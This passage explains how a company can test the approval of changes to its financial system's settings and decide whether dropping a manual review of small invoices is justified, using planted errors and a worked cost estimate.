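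Testing how changes to the system's settings are approved can also show that another approver is needed. Three days before the end of the quarter, internal audit might submit a test request to lower the posting threshold "to speed up the close". If both approvers agree without asking how the change would affect profit, the company should add an approver from outside the finance department.

Removing a check takes stronger evidence, because the company gives up something that might have worked. Suppose reviewers spend 60 hours a month on invoices under $500, and in a test with 60 planted errors they catch only two that the other checks miss. The true share of errors that only the reviewers catch could be as high as 11 percent. If these invoices contain 30 errors a month averaging $200, the review removes at most about three, or roughly $700 of misstatement. Those 60 hours would do far more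 good on the debt estimate or the wrong accounts.

The company should tell its auditor before dropping the review, because the auditor may be relying on it as a control. The company should also keep sampling small invoices, and repeat the test when the agent changes, to check that the reason for dropping the review still holds.
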